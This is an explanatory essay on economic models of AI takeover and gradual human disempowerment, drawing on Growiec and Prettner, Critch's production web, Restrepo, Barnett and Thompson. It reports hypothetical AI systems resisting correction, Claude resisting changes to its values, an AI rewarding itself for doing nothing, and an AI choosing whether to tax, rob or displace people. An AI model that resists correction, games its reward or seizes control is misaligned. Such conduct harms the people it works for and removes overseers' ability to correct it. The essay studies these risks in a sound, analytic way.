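Providing *C*₂, the consumption that the objective leaves out, uses up output and adds nothing to the AI's score, so the AI cuts it to the minimum. Growiec and Prettner suggest that *C*₂ might be fresh water, oxygen, certain nutrients or a survivable temperature. They write human consumption as the sum *C*₁ + *C*₂. Taken literally, this would let people make up for a lack of oxygen by consuming more of something else. The deaths in their model follow from a separate assumption that people can't live without *C*₂.

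This failure can take a long time to appear, because the AI may at first have no way to produce what it values without also providing what people need. People are safe until it finds one. For example, an AI that valued food production might keep rivers clean because crops need the water. If it learned to make food in sealed tanks with recycled water, it would lose that reason to keep the rivers clean. By then, people could have lived well under its rule for decades without seeing anything in its behaviour to warn them.

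A proxy can also be too broad and lead the AI to value something lethal alongside what people want. Growiec and Prettner's examples include bacteria that help produce energy but are deadly to people, and a new drug that brings bliss and addiction. The AI might supply plenty of food and water and still kill everyone with the extra item.

The fourth failure can happen even if the list of goods is correct. Growth has side effects, such as pollution, climate change or people's loss of purpose, that slowly raise the risk of extinction. When people are in charge, a richer society may notice the danger and spend more on safety, and some economists expect the risk to rise and then fall. An AI whose values were fixed before anyone understood the danger might never make that correction. In one version of the model, the yearly risk rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, and humanity's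 expected survival time after the takeover is √(π/(2*εg*)) years, where *g* is the growth rate and *ε* is the strength of the side effects. If *ε* is 0.001, that time is about 177 years at 5 per cent growth but 72 years at 30 per cent. Nobody has measured *ε*, so these figures illustrate how faster growth shortens survival time and are not predictions.

The AI might stop working. It could alter itself to receive endless reward for doing nothing, or it could expect a bad future by its own standards and switch itself off. People would then depend on automated factories that they couldn't run or repair. Growiec and Prettner leave open whether humanity would survive this. Because the harm comes from people's dependence on the AI, one that had looked after them perfectly could do as much damage by stopping as an indifferent one.

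### What the risk formula takes for granted

Growiec and Prettner combine these scenarios into a single probability:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

The probability that such an AI arrives within a chosen period is *p*₁, and the probability that it then takes over is *p*₂. Given a takeover, *p*₃ is the probability that it is misaligned from the start. If it isn't misaligned, *p*₄ is the probability that it is non-corrigible, meaning that it won't correct its objective when circumstances change or new facts emerge. If all four are 0.5, the misaligned path contributes 12.5 per cent and the non-corrigible path 6.25 per cent, for a total of about 19 per cent.

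In this example, halving the chance of takeover would halve the total to about 9 per cent, but halving the chance of initial misalignment would reduce it only to about 16 per cent, because an AI that starts out aligned can still become misaligned later. The four input probabilities are guesses. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for them, and chose values to match the overall figures that well-known people have given.

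The formula also rests on several disputed assumptions. Without a takeover, the risk of doom from AI is zero by definition, which excludes accidents and deliberate misuse, as Growiec and Prettner acknowledge. With a takeover, every misaligned AI leads to doom, even one whose objective gives people a little weight. Every aligned AI that can't correct itself also leads to doom, which assumes that it will certainly turn out to have a fatal flaw. "Doom" covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, so the 19 per cent is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

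In both optimisation problems, the takeover is complete and permanent. A single planner allocates all output, with no rival to bargain with and no human owner who keeps a farm. Growiec and Prettner expect the takeover to be irreversible because AI capabilities would keep growing much faster than human ones, but they don't test this reasoning in their equations. If people kept control of a tenth of the world's farmland and could defend it, neither problem would describe what happened to them. People die in those two cases because the planner assigns them nothing, not because of physical scarcity. Growiec and Prettner assume that energy is plentiful enough not to limit growth.

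The paper's main numerical results also depend heavily on an assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner ask what risk of immediate extinction a planner acting for all humanity should accept in return for growth of 30 per cent a year instead of 1.75 per cent. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, their preferred answer is at most 0.28 per cent. This answer assumes that the value of extra consumption falls so quickly that even unlimited wealth is worth only a finite amount, which they defend with empirical estimates of people's attitudes to risk. If that value falls a little more slowly, so that welfare grows with the logarithm of consumption, the acceptable risk rises to 45 per cent.

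### Learning from people instead of from a list

In all these models, someone gives an AI a short objective, but developers no longer build their leading systems that way. They train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. That writing mentions food, water and air so often that a system trained on it will almost certainly learn that people need them. It may also learn much of what people care about without anyone having to specify it.

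This objection is strong against the scenario in which a programmer forgets to mention oxygen, but weaker against the broader worry, because an AI can know about a need without giving it weight. A poacher, for example, may know more about elephants than most people who want to protect them. Ratings are also a proxy, since people can rate only what they see. An AI that learned to pursue high ratings would have an objective that left out everything the raters missed.

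Raters can easily miss later consequences. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses an AI assistant whose user will leave if dissatisfied. The assistant's objective counts nothing that happens after the user leaves, but the user still has to live with the results of bad advice. The assistant may therefore take risks that the user would refuse. This result is theoretical, but it extends the problem of the missing variable to an objective that covers everything people care about and stops counting too soon.

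Even plentiful human feedback may not make up for needs that an objective leaves out. Recommendation systems learn from the clicks and viewing habits of huge numbers of people, yet Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell link these systems' focus on engagement to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation. More clicks make such a system better at predicting clicks, but they don't add community well-being to its score. People can limit the harm by closing the app, and companies can limit it by changing the formula, the kind of revision Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

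Growiec and Prettner answer the objection in a footnote. They write that training on human feedback gradually makes unwanted outputs rarer, which is different from giving an agent goals compatible with humanity's long-term flourishing. They also say there is a consensus that the method won't work for the far more capable AI they have in mind, though citing only two writers is thin support for that. Their concern about AI that won't accept correction is supported by a 2024 experiment they mention, in which Anthropic's language model Claude resisted changes to its values. But the values Claude was protecting included a reluctance to help with harmful requests, so the experiment also suggests that training can instil some concern for people.

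In the example with goods and water, whether some concern for water can keep people alive depends on its weight and the size of the economy. Suppose the AI maximises √C₁ + *w*√C₂, where *w* is the weight its training left it with for water. At a weight of 0.5, it settles on 80 units of goods and 20 of water, just enough for people to survive. At 0.1, it provides about 1 unit of water, and they die. If the economy then grew a hundredfold, to 10,000 units, people would get 99 units of water at the same weight, almost five times what they need. At a weight of zero, they would get none, however large the economy became.

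People are saved in this example only if the AI values each extra unit of goods less than the last. If it valued C₁ + 0.1 × C₂ instead, it would spend everything on goods at any budget. People would also have to survive until the economy had grown enough. Still, the example suggests that people could survive under an AI that cared about them much less than one that selflessly cares about humanity's flourishing for ever. Growiec called the latter "a fragile, tiny target" in an online discussion, and he may be right.

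## How a competitive automated economy could stop serving people

Models with a single planner leave out competition, which could lead an economy to neglect people without anyone deciding that it should. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, wrote the production web stories to illustrate this possibility. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains four versions, which differ in who automates what and how fast.

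### The production web

In the first version, software companies sell a "management assistant" that analyses a firm's cash flow, messages and working relationships, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff on its own. Firms that keep human decision-makers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

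The most automated firms also negotiate fastest. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with one another and with robotic factories that can build almost anything. Together they can make everything they need, so they no longer depend on anyone outside the group. Their remaining employees retire with generous packages. Human-run banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records that might have shown them what the firms were doing.

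People benefit for a while because the automated firms sell them many goods very cheaply. Competition law is mainly concerned with harm to consumers, so regulators have no case while prices are low. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms then have no reason to appease anyone, and they gradually use up what people need to survive.

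In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Officials who want to shut down the web of firms would have to fight a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. In the fastest version, which takes little more than a year, automated trading organisations keep nearly everyone happy by giving away houses, cars and yachts, then begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

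All the versions end the same way because they share what Critch calls a "robust agent-agnostic process". His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process going. A firm that slows down to consult people loses business to one that doesn't, regardless of which firm it is or which jobs it automated first.

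Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as building AI systems with strong preferences against pushing people aside. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to skip the restaurant than to persuade one member. But the four versions of the scenario are not independent evidence for this view, since Critch based them all on the same assumption about competition.

### Whether firms that serve people would lose

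Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, challenged that assumption in the post's comments. He argued that an AI-run firm that faithfully served its shareholders could automate as fully as any rival, trade with the same partners and produce just as much. It would pay the profits to its owners, who could spend them on food, houses or art. Competition forces firms to produce efficiently, but Christiano saw no reason for it to determine who gets the proceeds.

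Another commenter replied that firms try to maximise the value of their shares, which is only a proxy for their shareholders' welfare. A shareholder can profit from a factory that poisons their own town. Critch's main answer was that firms that sought only to acquire more would outgrow firms that spent some of their wealth on people.

Christiano agreed that this would happen, but thought it would be extremely slow. In his example, most of the world saves 99 per cent of its income and one person saves 95 per cent. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of it has fallen by about half.

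To check this, suppose that wealth grows in proportion to saving. If the economy as a whole saves a fraction *S* of its income and grows by a factor *E*, someone who saves a fraction *s* becomes *E*^(*s*/*S*) times richer. With *S* at 0.99 and *E* at 10,000, the results are:

| Saving rate | Times richer | Share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900 | 69% |
| 80% | 1,700 | 17% |
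| 50% | 105 | 1% |
| 25% | 10 | 0.1% |

The 95 per cent saver keeps about 69 per cent of the original share, which is more than Christiano estimated. (If people save those fractions of their total wealth each period and the economy doubles every period, the saver keeps 58 per cent, which is closer to his figure.) But people who kept to today's global saving rate, which Christiano put at about 25 per cent, would end up ten times richer with a thousandth of their former share.

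In the table, the 99 per cent savers own nearly everything from the start. If they began with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and people owned the rest, the outcome would depend heavily on how much people saved. If people saved 50 per cent, their share would fall to half after the economy had grown about 215-fold. If they saved 95 per cent, the economy would have to grow by a factor of more than 10^47 first, which no physical economy could achieve. Machines might therefore come to own most of the world's wealth during a long boom if they saved much more than people did, but not if they saved only slightly more.

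Being 105 times richer makes it much easier to buy things the economy can make more of, such as cars, but helps less with buying land. If everyone spends the same fraction of their income on land, rents rise in step with total income, and the amount of land a person can rent falls in step with their share of that income. Someone who saved 50 per cent of their income and began by renting one hectare could afford only about 105 square metres at the end, roughly the floor area of a large flat. Farmers would face the same rents, so food would also become more expensive unless someone found a way to grow it on much less land. People who already owned a field could keep it, provided nobody taxed or forced them off it.

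Christiano added that taxes typically transfer far more from high savers to low savers than the gap in his example. Countries could compete by lowering taxes, but this would also work slowly, and war redistributes property much faster. He thought the obvious ways such competition could do harm were through insecure property rights and war.

Critch also made an argument that is harder to quantify. An automated chief executive might at first meet the board regularly to check that its decisions were what the board wanted. Because the meetings slow the company down, the board would gradually drop them, even though every board would prefer that all companies keep them. Christiano asked why a faithful AI wouldn't explain the danger. Critch replied that it might, but that the board would tell it to carry on anyway for fear of the company's rivals.

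Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If each decision preserved 99.99 per cent of a company's remaining concern for people, 37 per cent would be left after 10,000 decisions. This calculation assumes the errors all push in the same direction and nobody corrects them. Much of the disagreement between Critch and Christiano is about whether those assumptions hold.

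Another participant thought that governments would step in. By their figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of a world economy of $130 trillion, and China over $14 trillion, so only a few powers would have to agree. These powers already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they have avoided nuclear war with one another. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would also know that they would die along with everyone else.

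Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance that a race of this kind would cause human extinction this century, compared with at most 3 per cent for a takeover by a single AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 essay in which he put the chance of extinction through gradual loss of control at 50 per cent. These are personal judgements, and no one could calculate them from the production web stories.

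Christiano's objection is a convincing argument that competition alone would not make an automated economy stop serving people. That would also require AI systems that don't quite do what their owners want, or a large number of people who own nothing.

### Why economies and states have needed people

Most people own little and live mainly from their work. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that markets serve people largely because people earn money by working and firms make what those people will buy. If AI did the work, that income would go elsewhere, and firms would produce for whoever received it.

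The shift away from human workers could start before AI can do their work. If students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, fewer students will train for it and employers will spend less on training their staff. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more attractive. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety and minimum-wage rules for human workers, but face few such costs for AI systems.

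States depend on people in similar ways. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders and have families among the people they are told to control. Kulveit and colleagues consider this need at least as important as elections, because it restrains dictators too. An automated army would not refuse an order unless someone had designed it to, and automated surveillance could stop a revolt before it began.

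Culture has also had a crude safeguard, because a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems could spread beliefs among themselves, a belief that was deadly to people could persist after the people it killed were gone.

These institutions may not be able to protect people from one another's failures. If the state taxed AI companies and supported the unemployed, for example, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem to the state. People who once funded their government would depend on it for food, just as it needed them less as workers and soldiers. Companies could also use their growing profits to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

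Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and taxing AI revenues. They expect limits on AI to work only temporarily, because a country that gives up some growth to protect its citizens may fall behind one that doesn't. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people's gradual loss of influence. Their argument is based on history and reasoning about incentives, and doesn't yield an estimate of how likely this loss is or how long it would take.

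### Critics and later work

The economist Tyler Cowen asked in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) when humans were ever in control. He also pointed out that people were already copying DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, very cheaply, and asked why the future shouldn't have many owners and plenty of checks and balances. Wide ownership would address the fear that a few people end up with everything, but it does less to answer Critch, whose scenario has many competing firms from the start.

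Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts the link between taxes and political power. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he cites Mitt Romney's remark about the 47 per cent of Americans who paid no federal income tax but could still vote. But he agrees that the system keeps people around because it depends on their work, and expects that dependence to end. Another response, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, praises the point about deadly beliefs but argues that these routes to disempowerment still depend on misaligned AI and are much less worrying than AI that seeks power directly. This is close to Christiano's view of the production web.

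Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of AI could likewise cause upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", well before AI could replace everyone. Such expectations may produce strikes and new laws that slow automation. They can also speed it up, as when students avoid a profession they think is doomed. It's hard to predict which effect would be larger.

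Several papers from 2026 consider where the process would begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it would begin with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it states that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but it cites only one work, from 2014, which is too little to support such a large claim. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers would first lose out to other people who work with AI assistants, and only later to AI working alone. It also warns that people lose power if an AI's advice distorts what they believe, value or do, though not simply by following the advice.

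*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) offers a reason why governments might fail to respond. In the future it imagines, decades away, politicians rush to help when an industry visibly collapses but ignore the slow decline in how much people earn and decide. Elections continue, but representatives approve recommendations they can't understand. Because the scenario is imagined, it can illustrate this failure but not show that it is likely.

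### The comparison with oil states

Drago and his co-author Rudolf Laine compare the owners of labour-replacing AI with rentier states. They named the "intelligence curse" after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor and powerless populations.

The record of such states is mixed. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had a long-ruling autocrat and resource income of just over $8,000 a head. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers provide welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt.

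Norway did better still. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen, and Norwegians are among the best-off people in the world. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and a working legal system before it found oil. A commenter on Drago's essays objects that Norway and the Congo, the essays' example of failure, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions explain Norway's success.

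Larger comparisons also cast doubt on the resource curse. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner argue that the political curse, in which oil undermines democracy, is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They find no evidence of it even there after correcting for survivorship bias, the distortion from looking only at cases that lasted. Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and oil may have helped some new democracies survive. Frankel (2026) questions the economic curse in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, writing that experience in Norway, Australia, Chile and the United States doesn't support the claim that oil and gas necessarily crowd out manufacturing.

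The resource curse is therefore a weak basis for predicting that governments with AI income would abandon their citizens. Oil states are an imperfect test, since they still need human soldiers and officials. Drago and Laine argue that AI could replace them and help rulers detect a revolt early. Then the threat of revolt, which Eibl and Hertog think helped Omanis, would no longer protect anyone.

Another difference makes the comparison less alarming. An oil field brings in easy profits because competitors can't copy it, whereas AI companies have to keep spending to stay ahead of rivals who might undercut them. If competition kept AI cheap, the easy profits would go to the owners of things that remained scarce, such as land and power stations, and some of those owners would be ordinary people.

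Norway's history suggests that the order of events matters. *Position* (2026) proposes taxing AI companies by the token, the small unit of text that language models process, and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. The paper overstates its case by listing Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, but its advice on timing doesn't depend on that claim. Voters are in a better position to demand a share of AI income while they still have work and influence.

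### Whether a growth economy is itself misaligned

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) take the more radical view that the economy was misaligned before AI arrived. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they write from the perspective of post-growth economics, which rejects rising national income as a goal for rich countries. They argue that people can hardly expect AI to serve human welfare and the environment if they build it in an economy that pursues endless growth instead. They point out that humanity has already crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", limits within which scientists think the Earth remains safe for people, while billions still lack essentials.

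The proposal is to replace maximising with satisficing, in a stricter sense than Herbert Simon's. The economy would have to meet many minimum needs at once, and plenty of one good could not make up for too little of another. It would also have to stay within environmental limits. This addresses the problem of the missing variable fairly directly, since water would have its own threshold, but only if someone included it in the list of needs.

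To enforce the limits, O'Neill and colleagues propose resource caps, which are physical ceilings on energy or material use. A cap might restrict how much electricity data centres use or how much computation is allowed. They prefer caps to relying on efficiency because of the rebound effect, in which a factory that learns to make each item with less energy often makes many more items. They also suggest taxes on environmental damage, so that energy-intensive AI would be worth running only if its benefits were large enough.

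Economists have long objected to plans for replacing markets. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central authority could gather all the scattered knowledge that market prices reflect. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge a related objection, that planning an economy efficiently takes too much computation, but reply that advanced AI might solve this problem. This reply is awkward for people worried about losing control, because using AI this way would put it close to the position of Growiec and Prettner's all-powerful planner. The objection to planning applies less to caps alone, since a government can set a total and let firms trade permits within it.

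However, the design of a cap matters. If a government limited total energy use and auctioned the permits, AI-run firms could outbid households, and people's falling share would be more dangerous because the total could not grow. Limiting only data centres' energy use, or reserving some energy for households, would avoid this. Under either policy, firms could still move to countries without a cap, a problem that Kulveit and colleagues raise.

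The claim that a growth economy would train AI to value growth for its own sake is weaker, since a company can seek profit without building an AI designed to aim at endless economic growth. The argument is stronger as a description of pressure on firms, which is how Critch uses it.

### What would turn poverty into death

Poor people can survive if somebody supports them, and keeping everyone alive would not be very expensive for a rich economy. At $3 a day, the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, eight billion people would need about $8.8 trillion a year, or 7 per cent of a $130 trillion world economy. If the economy grew tenfold and the price of necessities stayed the same, that share would fall to 0.7 per cent. If competition for land and energy pushed those prices up tenfold as well, the share would still be 7 per cent. Most rich countries already collect several times that share of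 their income in taxes.

Mass death from poverty would require several protections to fail together. People's wages would have to fall below subsistence, and they would have to own too little to live on. Governments would have to refuse to support them, and they would have to be unable to grow food or take it by force. A breakdown of supplies could kill people faster. If firms stopped running the farms, pumps and power lines that people rely on, even people with money might die before anyone could get these systems running again.

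Ownership would protect those who had it, much as savings and pensions support retired people today. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, doubts this protection would last. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to others, and kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. Both groups lost influence but still lived very comfortably, so these examples are weak evidence that owners would starve. The greater risk is to people who never owned much, and to everyone if nobody enforces property rights any more.

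*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that considers whether AI-run corporations would speed up human disempowerment, argues that the protection against most of it will be political, because people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a good answer as long as the police and army, human or automated, obey elected governments. Voters would have good reason to elect a government that fed them, and it could afford to. But if an automated police and army obeyed only a ruler who no longer needed the population, or obeyed nobody, people could elect such a government and still go hungry.

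Competition between countries could still tempt a democratic government to cut support, but the saving calculation suggests that the temptation would be modest. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One saves 99 per cent of its income, and the other saves 92 per cent because it spends 7 per cent on keeping its people alive. By the time the first economy has grown 10,000-fold, the second will be about half its size. That gap might be dangerous in a war, but the two countries would have had that whole period of growth to negotiate a peace.

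## Whether a powerful AI would trade with people, tax them or rob them

Trade with a powerful AI, like government support, could keep people fed in an automated economy. An AI that gave their welfare no weight might still have a use for something they make or own, and would then have a reason to pay for it. It might instead take a share of their output every year, or take everything at once. Economists have long studied how the strong deal with the weak, and a few have recently applied their models to AI.

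### Why a better worker hires a worse one

Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Doing her own tax return would take her half an hour and lose her $500 of legal work. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice saves $200 by hiring her. Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns, meaning that she gives up less by doing them than Alice would, even though Alice is twice as fast.

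In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) applies this reasoning to machines. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can run either an AI doctor for an hour, producing $1,000 of value, or an AI electrical engineer, producing $2,000. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. The AI is five times as productive at medicine, but using the computing power for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medical care, so the human sees the patients.

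The example works because computing power is scarce and people can work without using it. Many technologists reply that computing power will become extremely cheap. Smith answers that a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for it, so diverting it to ordinary jobs would remain expensive. If average income reached $10 million a year, people would readily pay $300 for a haircut. Smith says this future is possible but not guaranteed.

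### A wage that doesn't buy food

Suppose a machine can do a day of somebody's work for $2, including whatever else its chips and electricity could have earned. No employer would then pay a person more than $2 for that day. The person would still have a comparative advantage in something, and both sides would still gain from the deal, but the person couldn't live on the wage if the food, water, energy and space they need cost $5 a day.

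Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how wages might fall that far. (This Barnett wrote for the research group Epoch AI and is not the MIRI researcher of the same surname.) AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

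*L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. For example, let *a* be 0.6, *b* 0.3 and *c* 0.1. If AI workers multiply the labour supply a thousandfold and nothing else grows, the wage falls by 94 per cent. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage still falls by half, because the amount of land hasn't changed. Doubling the level of technology would then return the wage to its original level.

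Technology might well more than offset the shortage of land for many years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Barnett argues that it can't do so for ever. Even 1 per cent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, wages gradually fall towards the cost of maintaining a worker. In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence, because people would starve and the resulting shortage of workers would push wages back up. AI workers would remove this floor if they cost less to run than a person costs to feed.

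Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within a century. The argument about physical limits does little to support either figure, since Barnett thinks those limits are far off. The 20-year estimate depends more on whether AI workers multiply faster than the factories and railways they need.

Barnett stresses that even if wages are low, people could live on investments, welfare or charity, and he is optimistic overall. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further and expect full automation to make most people vastly better off while wages collapse. They published this on the blog of Mechanize, an automation company.

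### What happened to the horses

Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but their numbers still collapsed. They needed urban land for stables and people to look after them, and both became more valuable in other uses. Food became cheaper, so Smith rules it out as the cause. *On comparative advantage and AGI* concludes more generally that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

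Smith thinks people could be priced out of energy as horses were priced out of urban land. If anyone could turn more energy into more computing power without limit, AI owners might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. In practice, turning energy into chips is difficult. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, so computing power may stay scarce for reasons unrelated to what people need. People can also vote, unlike horses, and Smith expects most governments to step in before their citizens starve. In the 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith puts this danger first and recommends limits on the energy and land that data centres can use.

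In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out the long-run wage more formally. In the model, either people or computing power can do any kind of work. Some work, such as producing food and energy, is a bottleneck, meaning that it has to expand for the economy to keep growing. As computing power becomes abundant, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. A worker's wage then equals the value of the computing power their work saves. If it takes 100 units of computing power to replicate a day of someone's work and each unit is worth 5 cents, the daily wage is $5. At 2 cents a unit, it is $2.

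This seems to contradict comparative advantage, which suggests that people and machines should each specialise. Restrepo replies that if one of two trading countries is large enough, it makes both goods and its costs set their relative price. AI is the large country in this comparison because of its computing power. A human brain may perform up to 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion brains could perform up to about 10^28, while one estimate of the economy's eventual computing power is 10^54. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero.

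Average wages nevertheless rise in Restrepo's basic model. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so workers as a whole must earn at least that much. Wages then level off while the economy keeps growing, so workers gain less than Smith hopes. If AI also does scientific research, each unit of computing power becomes more productive, and the model's equations imply that wages keep rising, though more slowly than output.

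The fenced-off zone needs land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if these are scarce, because people in the zone would have to outbid the machines for them. Restrepo adds that wages and rents together would still rise, which helps people who own land.

Forecasts differ widely. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economist Seth Benzell and his co-host Andrey Fradkin discuss Restrepo's paper. Benzell put the chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today at 70 per cent before reading the paper and 71 per cent afterwards, while Fradkin stayed agnostic. The stakes are smaller over the next few years. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which looks ahead to 2030, wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without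 AI, while other wages gain.

### When robbery doesn't pay

Wages matter only if the stronger side chooses to pay them. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) when an AI that could take people's property would choose not to. In the model, people own zinc that an AI wants for making paperclips, and the AI gives human welfare no weight. Thompson then makes people's position worse one step at a time.

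At first, people can still punish theft, for example by capping the AI's electricity. Punishing the AI also hurts people, so the threat is credible only if the theft would hurt them more. If they lose 50 from a theft and would lose 20 by retaking the zinc and punishing the AI, they will do it, and an AI that foresees this buys the zinc instead. If they lose only 10 from the theft, they tolerate it, so the AI steals. Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime. Thompson's game ends after a single theft, but an AI might commit millions of small ones, and people who expected that would have good reason to punish the first.

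Next, the AI becomes too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control neighbouring areas. If it takes everything, people move to a rival that takes less, and they bring some of their productive capacity with them. A patient AI therefore takes little enough that people stay. This protection disappears if the AIs collude. Thompson also assumes that some rival will take less, and doesn't derive this from competition between the AIs. Moving also works better for skilled workers than for farmers, who can't take their land with them.

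In the third case, a single AI controls everything and people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson: a ruler who expects to stay has a stake in what the country produces. If the AI robs people, it gets a large amount *S* at once but only *s* in each later period, because people have lost the means or the motive to produce much. If it taxes them, it gets *T* in every period. With a discount factor of *δ*, the two policies are worth:

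- taxing: *T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − *δ*)
- robbing: *S* + *δs* + *δ*²*s* + … = *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*)

Taxing is at least as good if *T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives *T* ≥ *S* − *δ*(*S* − *s*), which rearranges to Thompson's condition:

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right-hand side is the extra zinc the AI gets today by robbing people, and the left-hand side is the discounted value of the later loss of output. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the condition becomes 90*δ* ≥ 60, so the AI taxes people when its discount factor is at least two-thirds.

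Thompson expects a digital AI to meet that condition, because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. It might bind itself to a fixed tax rate to encourage people to produce more. By the same reasoning, a patient AI would keep pollution low enough for people to work.

Being taxed by such an AI would still be grim for people, who would get nothing in return. Thompson notes that the model also describes a slave owner, who provides food, healthcare and education only as far as they raise output. People whose work would never cover their keep would have to hope that leaving them alone would take few of the AI's resources.

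### If machines would use the land better

Thompson's condition depends on *s* being small, which means the AI has little use for the place once it has ruined the people in it. But people occupy land and use water and energy. Suppose machines on the same land would yield 60 a period once people were gone. Then *s* is 60 instead of 10, and the condition becomes 40*δ* ≥ 60. The discount factor would have to be at least 1.5, which is impossible.

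| Discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of robbing if *s* = 10 | Value of robbing if *s* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | 160 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 140 | 340 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 290 | 1,240 |

In the last column, people are not safe however patient the AI is. More patience makes things worse for them, because a patient AI gains more from decades of better-used land. The same is true whenever *s* is at least as large as *T*. Thompson rules this case out by assuming that the AI gets more per period from taxing people than it could get after robbing them.

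Replacing people with machines would presumably cost something. If the machines cost 300 to build, an AI with a discount factor below two-thirds robs people but doesn't replace them. Between two-thirds and about 0.92, it taxes them. Above that, it builds the machines and clears people off the land. People are therefore safest under a moderately patient AI, and the very long horizon that Thompson finds reassuring becomes a reason for concern.

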